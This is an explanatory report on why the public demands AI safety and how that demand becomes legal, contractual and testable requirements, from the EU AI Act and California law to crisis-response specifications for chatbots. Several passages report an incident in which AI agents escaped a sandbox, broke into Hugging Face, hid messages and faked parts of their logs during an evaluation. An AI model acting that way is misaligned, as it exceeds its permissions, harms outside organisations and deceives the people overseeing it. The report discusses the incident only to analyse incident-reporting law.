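The findings also give companies a questionable incentive to market AI to people who know less about it. Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses may benefit from doing so, although they warn against exploiting these customers. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, adds that emphasising the magic of AI may lead customers to overestimate what it can do. Overestimating a product would increase customers' trust in it without making it more trustworthy.

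A 2026 German survey seems to link knowledge of AI to fear of it. TNW's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most* (2026) reports that the Technical University of Darmstadt surveyed more than 2,000 people. About 43% of those with very strong AI knowledge expected that AI could soon take over their work, a higher share than among people who knew less.

The headline overstates the finding, which is about jobs, not safety. People who know AI very well often write code, reports or analyses for a living, and AI can do much of this work. Their occupation may therefore make them more worried than a plumber, regardless of what they have learned about AI. In the same survey, respondents' main worries about AI were false output and data protection, both of which developers can address with requirements.

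### Other explanations for the demand

News of incidents could explain why concern has grown so quickly. In Navigator's polls, the share of people who named AI as a top-five issue rose from 11% in August 2026 to 16% in September and 21% in October. Knowledge of how AI works can hardly have spread that fast. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Quinnipiac introduced its September poll by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. But an election campaign was also under way, and politicians may have drawn attention to AI for their own reasons.

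The July intrusion cannot have caused the change in Gallup's figures, because Gallup finished its interviews in May. The sexualised images that Grok produced in January could have contributed, but showing this would require also asking respondents which incidents they had heard about.

If news is responsible, whether the common explanation is right depends partly on what "understanding" means. A person can know about deepfake scams without knowing how a model produces an image. One of Lundgren and Tallberg's three test questions was about deepfakes, so their measure combines awareness of harm with technical knowledge. It is more plausible that people demand more safety as they learn what AI has done than as they learn how it works.

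Personal experience with AI can lead people to demand either more safety or less. Gillespie and colleagues found that 43% of people had experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI, such as inaccurate results or a loss of human contact, while 73% reported benefits, including better access to information and greater efficiency. The same person may have both good and bad experiences.

Fear of job losses fits the American trend well. Gallup found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Among those under 30, who also turned against AI most sharply, it rose from 62% to 75%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. In Navigator's poll, people who were anxious about their own finances or the country's economy were also more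 anxious about AI.

People who want AI regulated because they fear for jobs are not really demanding safer products. Testing and safeguards can't satisfy them, because an AI system that never makes a mistake would replace an accountant more easily than one that needs constant checking. Polls with questions only about "regulation" don't separate this concern from worries about harmful output.

Distrust of companies is widespread, but it is a weak explanation for rising demand for safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly did not rise between 2024 and 2026; it was 59% in both years. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation.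 Distrust may matter more to who people think should do the checking. When Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and only 21% included AI companies.

Political loyalty also affects the answers. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Differences in how much each group learned about AI are unlikely to explain these opposite changes.

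Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found that politics also played a role in Germany. They analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people with a Bayesian network, a model that shows which answers help to predict which others. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the EU's planned AI law. Support for legal requirements, however, depended strongly on whether people thought the planned rules were adequate and on which party they intended to vote for. The researchers fixed some directions of influence in advance, for example that political preference could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so the model does not prove what caused what.

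Comparisons between countries also give mixed results. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in emerging economies also rated their own AI literacy higher and were more likely to consider existing safeguards adequate. In Tully and colleagues' first study, however, people in countries with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI.

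Differences in how the studies measured knowledge could explain much of this conflict. A country can have many confident users and few AI engineers, or the reverse. Countries also differ in wealth, trust in government and what people hope to gain from AI. Tully and colleagues still found the link after adjusting for national income, education and life expectancy, but 27 countries are too few to rule out every other explanation.

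### What experiments can show

Almost all of this evidence compares people who already differ in their knowledge or experience of AI. Those who know more may have other reasons to support regulation, and worry about AI may lead people to learn about it, rather than the reverse. An experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning who gets the experience or the information.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran such an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. People who had direct contact with generative AI became more positive about it and did not feel at greater risk from it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policies. People can therefore think better of AI and also want more government protection, much as the frequent users in Navigator's poll liked AI and still wanted more regulation.

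This is causal evidence against the idea that contact with AI is enough to make people wary. But using a tool is different from learning how it works or seeing it fail, and the experiment measured support for social policy rather than for safety standards.

The other experiments described here did not vary how much people knew about AI, so they cannot establish that better understanding makes a person demand more safety. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposed regulations, which let them conclude that a safety goal makes a regulation more popular. Tully and colleagues varied the tasks in their last study but only measured AI literacy, which they say is difficult to change in a short time.

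A direct test would randomly give people a lesson on how language models work, an account of a real AI failure, or a text about something else. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask all of them about safety standards and regulation. Comparing the three groups would separate technical understanding from awareness of harm, and the delay would show whether any effect lasts. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

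*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who favour more regulation without and with the lesson, and 7.84 is the usual factor for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the lesson raised support from 66% to 71%, each group would need about 1,350 people, or roughly 4,000 in total. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more than three times as many. The researchers would have to choose their question carefully, because if 86% of people already answer yes, a lesson can't raise support much.

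## How do public demands become obligations on developers?

Public support for independent safety standards, even the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, doesn't bind any company. Developers have to act when a legislature passes a statute, a regulator uses a power it already holds, a court orders them to pay, or a buyer or insurer makes safety a condition of a contract. Companies and governments bargain over many of these steps, so the final obligation may be much weaker than the one the public wanted.

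### Statutes

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Others are AI systems in products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A company that sells software for scoring job applicants in Europe will have to:

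- look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life;
- train and test it on data that represent the people it will score;
- document how it works and make it keep automatic records;
- tell employers how accurate it is and where it fails;
- design it so that a person can understand, override and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a developer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The standards are late, and many countries are late in setting up their national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August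 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. National authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authority.

Systems that reach the market before the new dates are also exempt unless the developer later makes a significant change to the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could launch its hiring software in November 2027 and stay outside the duties until it makes such a change. Few developers go long without updating their AI software, so the reach of the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators count a newly trained model as a significant change.

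One new ban came quickly, and since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards against them. But the ban on intimate images covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so many of the pictures in which Grok put women in bikinis would probably still be legal under it.

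California has taken a different approach with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The statute lets the developer decide most of what the framework promises and makes those promises enforceable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise, while governments can check their claims and learn what later laws should require. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

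Legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its duties on high-risk AI systems is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

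California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. SB 243 doesn't specify how often the protocol must work, so an operator could comply and still have a chatbot that misses warning signs late in a long conversation.

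| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 and SB 243 in California | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU duty to tell people they are talking to a machine | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties, Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
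| EU high-risk duties, Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |

Almost none of this applies to the appliance shop's chatbot. Customer service is not a high-risk use in the EU, SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, and a dangerous answer about a heater falls far short of a catastrophic risk. If the shop sold to customers in the EU, its main duty under the AI Act would be to make clear that they were talking to a machine. A customer who received a wrong answer would have to rely on older law.

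### Powers that regulators already have

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that is much older than AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a developer advertises its chatbot as safe for children, the FTC can therefore check that claim, even though no statute required the developer to make it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

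In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. So far the companies are obliged only to answer the FTC's demands, and the agency has not announced a finding against either.

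The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began using its new powers at about the same time. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, received extra questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

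Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI attributes most of the July activity to a model it never intended to release. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that stem from development. The text supports both readings, and the EU's courts may have to choose between them.

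*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to be ready to go further, up to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the EU needs its own capacity to check what developers declare. Without it, the Commission has to rely mainly on companies' own accounts when it requests information.

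### Courts

A person harmed by a chatbot can sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison in 1947. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a check on answers about electrical products would cost the shop £5,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a £400,000 fire from 3% to 1%. The check would prevent an expected loss of £8,000 a year, so leaving it out looks careless. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the comparison explains why incident records matter in litigation. Once other companies' failures are public, a developer can't easily argue that the same failure in its own product was unforeseeable.

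Deployers can be liable too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The shop would have a similarly weak defense for the answer about the heater.

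Developers sometimes win in court. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and the judge found no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. A warning is a weaker defence if the user is a distressed teenager who depends on the chatbot.

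Product liability can make a claim easier because the victim often has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product, since American courts have traditionally treated the ideas in books and films differently from faulty objects. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeal court could review either ruling, so other judges can still disagree.

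The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a developer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, its product may be presumed defective. This could help people who can't see how a system works, although they would still have to show that they suffered harm.

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). The families had sued before then, but this doesn't show that their lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, because companies also fail when revenue falls short of costs or investors withdraw. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32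 million, subject to court approval. In an American bankruptcy, most lawsuits against the company stop, and victims without security for their claims share what remains with other creditors. If $30 million remained for $200 million of such claims, each claimant would receive 15 cents on the dollar.

### Buyers and insurers

A large buyer can impose requirements without new legislation. The US government does this through instructions from the White House budget office to federal agencies. The April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer an appeal to those it affects. Agencies that can't meet these minimum practices are supposed to stop using the system. The memorandum binds only agencies, but a developer that can't supply the evidence an agency needs may lose the sale. A companion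 memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training public AI products on non-public government data without consent.

European law will require some contracts of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amendments to the AI Act, includes a rule that a company building a high-risk system with someone else's model must have a written agreement with the model's supplier. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. The hiring software company could use this rule to demand test results it would not otherwise see. However, if the supplier of a complete AI system has clearly ruled out its conversion into a high-risk one, the supplier does not have to give its documentation to a company that converts it anyway.

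The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (September 2026) counts financial, health-care and life sciences firms among the largest buyers of AI and urges them to do more. A bank with a contract worth millions can negotiate over testing and incident notices, but the appliance shop will probably have to accept the software company's standard terms. Those terms may limit what the shop can recover after a fire.

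Insurers influence developers and deployers by deciding what to cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, as well as for harms such as defamation. A business with this exclusion would have to pay for such harm itself, which gives it a reason to ask its AI supplier for better safeguards or a promise of compensation. Other insurers cover AI failures but set conditions. Armilla, a Canadian company that sells such policies through Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before insuring it.

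A model used by many businesses is hard to insure because they can all suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance per year of a £100,000 loss. The expected cost is £1 million a year. If the shops' failures are independent, the insurer will rarely have to pay more than 20 claims, or £2 million. If all the shops use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing £100 million and otherwise owes nothing. The expected cost is still £1 million, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Better records of past failures would help insurers set prices, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this among the uses of incident reports.

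### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident

Incident reporting illustrates how a popular demand can lose much of its force as legislators write it into law. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Hugging Face intrusion sounds like an obvious case. But at a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

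| What the law covers | How the Hugging Face incident compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | Far below the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
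| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Agents hid messages and faked parts of their logs, but during an evaluation |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the harm thresholds and the exclusion for evaluations. But a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The state would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law provides no way to measure that.

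The harm thresholds come partly from bargaining in 2025, when legislators limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The emergency office defends a narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But requiring reports only after harm occurs can leave many warnings unreported. If 1 escape in 50 causes reportable harm, the chance that the first ten escapes all go unreported is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

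A report would not have informed the public either, because the law exempts critical incident reports from public records requests. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the state's emergency office (Cal OES), lets developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the intrusion, and OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53.

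OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published in September 2026, also finds gaps in the EU rules, which require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. METR and Redwood Research, the research groups that investigated the intrusion, had access only because OpenAI chose to give it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May, and that the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

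GovAI makes seven recommendations. Two would extend reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Three would improve investigations through independent investigators for sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. Another recommendation is for governments to try out safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. The last would require developers to plan how to fix failures, show that they had fixed them and share the lessons across the industry.

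The proposal on near misses needs a limit, because if it covered every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, a company that runs millions of tests could overwhelm the office with reports. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory reports of defined incidents with voluntary and citizen reporting of the rest, and creating an independent investigation agency. This would keep the legal duty clear and give staff and outsiders a place to report weaker signals. Safe harbours pose a harder choice, because the protection that encourages a company to be candid may also spare it a penalty that its victims think it deserves.

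### Binding rules or voluntary commitments?

Some governments have relied mainly on voluntary measures. Rough reports that in 2024 the British government promised binding rules for the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them by October. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British law in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

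The case for voluntary commitments is that they are faster and more flexible than law and reach further. The EU took years to pass its duties for high-risk AI, then postponed them because the standards weren't ready. By contrast, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Companies can share alerts across borders, including in places where California's reporting duty has no force. But the pact sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

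Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an earlier voluntary agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but reports that the details of how they use it are unclear. A voluntary system can work well without publicity, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it does.

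*AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to board. The comparison supports eventual binding rules, but Teo presented them as something for later. For now Singapore develops tests, evaluates models and issues guidance. Aviation regulators also have an advantage, because they approve a design that may stay in service for decades, while a chatbot's developer may replace the model several times a year.

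Cost is the most common objection to binding rules. The EU partly accepts it, acknowledging in its amendments that compliance is a heavier burden than expected and letting smaller companies use simplified documentation. A compliance system that costs €100,000 would take 10% of the yearly revenue of a company earning €1 million, but only 0.001% for one earning €10 billion. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for disclosure and incident reporting, rather than technical mandates or approval before release, because this leaves room for experimentation. The Hugging Face incident weakens that argument, because California's law was too narrow to require disclosure of a serious failure. But a broader reporting duty would have closed this gap, so the incident doesn't show that the state should approve every model.

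Developers may have to report the same event under several definitions and deadlines, because SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois and the US has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's law allows for this by letting the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, and Khanna said that federal regulation was the better way. But a single national rule could be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favors the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed, which would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks.

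Critics also warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for leading developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Judging by the compliance figures, expensive rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. SB 53 largely avoids this by placing its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. In California, industry influence has more visibly weakened rules. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

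A shortage of independent experts can also lead to capture. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors now works at the California emergency office, another has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These disclosures show how often the same people move between companies and the bodies that advise on or enforce the rules, though they do not show that any of them gave biased advice. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes an industry body, authorised by Congress, that could set and enforce standards and certify evaluators. Such a body could draw on companies' expertise, but it would also give them another way to exert influence. The article therefore recommends that companies pay for evaluators through a separate non-profit, so that no evaluator depends directly on the company it assesses.

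## How is a demand turned into a requirement that can be tested?

California's law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts but does not specify how often it must work. The EU's law on high-risk systems requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Developers have to supply the missing detail. Software engineers call this work requirements engineering, which means finding out what people need from a system, writing it down precisely and checking that the result is right. One example is the demand that a general chatbot must point a user who expresses suicidal intent to crisis help. Few people would dispute this demand, but a developer has to make several debatable choices before anyone can test it.

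### Why principles gave developers little guidance

Developers had many lists of principles to choose from, but the lists differed. *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2023) compared the EU's draft AI law with guidelines from the engineering association IEEE, the Japanese government, UNESCO and the OECD. All five defined transparency and accountability, but only the EU draft discussed accuracy. Many of the frameworks the paper reviewed for putting such principles into practice left out requirements engineering, so developers had goals but no method for turning them into specifications.

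Without legal consequences, developers also often gave compliance with the principles a low priority, Siqueira de Cerqueira writes in *Trustworthy Requirements Generation for EU AI Act Compliance*. The AI Act added legal consequences, but its 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes are hard to translate into software without legal training. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) cites research in which practitioners asked for guidelines they could act on.

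In 2020, the European expert group published a checklist called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). A development team answers questions about each of the group's seven requirements. This can bring up a subject the team would have overlooked, but the team can answer every question about robustness without naming a failure rate.

There is little evidence on how well ALTAI works in practice. A European research project on Parkinson's disease applied it from design through testing with patients, and asked ten of its developers and data scientists to rate the relevance of 17 parts of the checklist. They consistently rated technical accuracy, data governance and privacy as highly relevant, and ranked societal impact last. Ten people on one project can't represent a profession, and their ratings don't show whether the checklist made anything safer. But the ratings suggest that a team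 of engineers may skip the social questions unless someone else insists on them.

### The context of use and the people at risk

Villamizar and colleagues propose combining two existing methods, AMDiRE and PerSpecML. AMDiRE organises a project's documents into three layers. The context specification explains why the system is needed, the requirements specification states what it must do, and the system specification describes how it will do it. AMDiRE also defines who is responsible for each document. PerSpecML helps a team fill in these documents. It lists 60 concerns linked to 28 tasks and groups them into five perspectives: the system's objectives, user experience, infrastructure, the model and the data.

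The combination is still a proposal, illustrated with an imaginary hiring platform. One sample entry reads, "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which states a duty but no condition that a tester could check. Working through the layers in order still makes sense, because a developer who starts with the system specification may build a crisis banner before anyone has asked which users need it.

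The chatbot's developer first writes down the context of use. Suppose the chatbot is a text service for the general public in the United States, in English and Spanish, for users aged 13 and over, with conversations of up to 300 messages and no staff on duty. The context matters because engineers can validate a system only for its intended use, according to *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company Thales. If the developer later adds a voice mode, the old test results do not cover it.

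Next comes a list of who could be harmed and how. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, recommend a risk register, a catalogue of risks with their likelihood and consequences. Much of the material for this register is in Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have experienced suicidal crises. The register could include:

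- a user who states an intention to die and gets no usable route to help;
- a user who only hints at it, for example by writing about being a burden to others;
- a user who won't call a helpline for fear of the police or a forced stay in hospital;
- a teenager who gets advice meant for adults;
- a student, novelist or bereaved relative who asks about suicide and is treated as an emergency.

The last entry is easy to forget because the user is not in danger. Without it, any requirement on the first four would seem to have no drawbacks.

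### Writing the requirement

According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, every requirement needs acceptance criteria that a person or a machine can later check (*Verifiable RAI Requirement*, where "RAI" means responsible AI). If nobody can tell whether the system meets a requirement, the team should revise or remove it.

A first draft for the chatbot might read:

> The chatbot should respond appropriately to users in distress.

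Two testers could read the same reply and disagree about whether it was appropriate, and neither would be wrong. A testable version is longer:

> When a user in the United States says in English or Spanish that they intend to end their life, the chatbot's next reply must name a crisis service that fits the user's age and location, explain how to reach it, and encourage the user to contact it now. The reply must not describe a method of suicide or endorse suicide. This applies at every point in a conversation of up to 300 messages. A reply that breaks any part of this rule is a failure. The failure rate must be below 1%, with 95% confidence.

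A shorter rule requiring only that the reply contain a helpline number would be easier to check but would miss serious failures. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test in which a language model played a suicidal teenage girl. In one reply, Grok 4.3 gave her two crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. Software that searched only for a helpline number would have passed that reply. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a chatbot that shows a number and ends the conversation may not give adequate support by clinical standards.

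The words about age and location reflect a scale that *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of mental health tests, uses to grade replies. A reply can acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid harmful content and encourage the user to seek help, but still miss the top grade if the resources it suggests do not fit the user.

The testable version covers only people who state their intention. For users who only hint at it, the developer needs a second requirement, such as having the application ask directly about suicidal thoughts. VERA-MH, a set of automated tests in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), likewise gives separate scores for detecting a possible risk, confirming it with a clear question, and guiding the user to human care.

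Some values are hard to measure, a weakness in CSIRO's rule that the agency partly acknowledges. A reply could fully meet the testable version of the requirement and still sound cold and impersonal. If the team removed "supportive" from its specification because it couldn't be reduced to a formula, the chatbot could get worse without failing any test. Clinicians' ratings would measure support imperfectly, but using them would be better than deleting the requirement. CSIRO cites two research papers for the pattern's "known uses" but names no product that became safer because of the pattern.

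Software can also draft requirements. Siqueira de Cerqueira's tool, TERE4AI, takes a description of an AI system, assigns it to one of the AI Act's risk categories, and produces requirements with legal citations and criteria for checking them. The tool has processed example systems from every category, but the planned comparison with an unaided language model and review by legal experts have not yet been done. It would also be of limited use for the crisis requirement, which does not come from the AI Act.

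Work on crisis conversations suggests that scoring criteria drafted by a language model need heavy editing. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had a model draft 4,613 criteria from clinicians' notes. The clinicians kept only 531 word for word and added 1,731 of their own.

### Choosing a measure and a test set

Rein and colleagues used the finished criteria to test 25 language models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and gave each criterion a weight. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

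Their results also show how much depends on the definition of failure. Among the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action on crisis resources in 35.3%. That sounds alarming, but a missed action could be one specific service or safety step in an otherwise helpful reply. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% offered none at any point. If all the other conversations did offer a route, the same replies give three very different failure rates:

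| Definition of failure | Share of recognised crises |
|---|---|
| The reply misses any resource action that the clinicians specified | 35.3% |
| The final reply offers no route to human help | About 6% |
| The whole conversation offers no route to human help | About 2% |

A company could choose the last definition to get a flattering number, and a campaigner could choose the first. The testable requirement is closest to the second definition, since both concern the chatbot's next reply, but it is stricter because it also specifies what the route must include.

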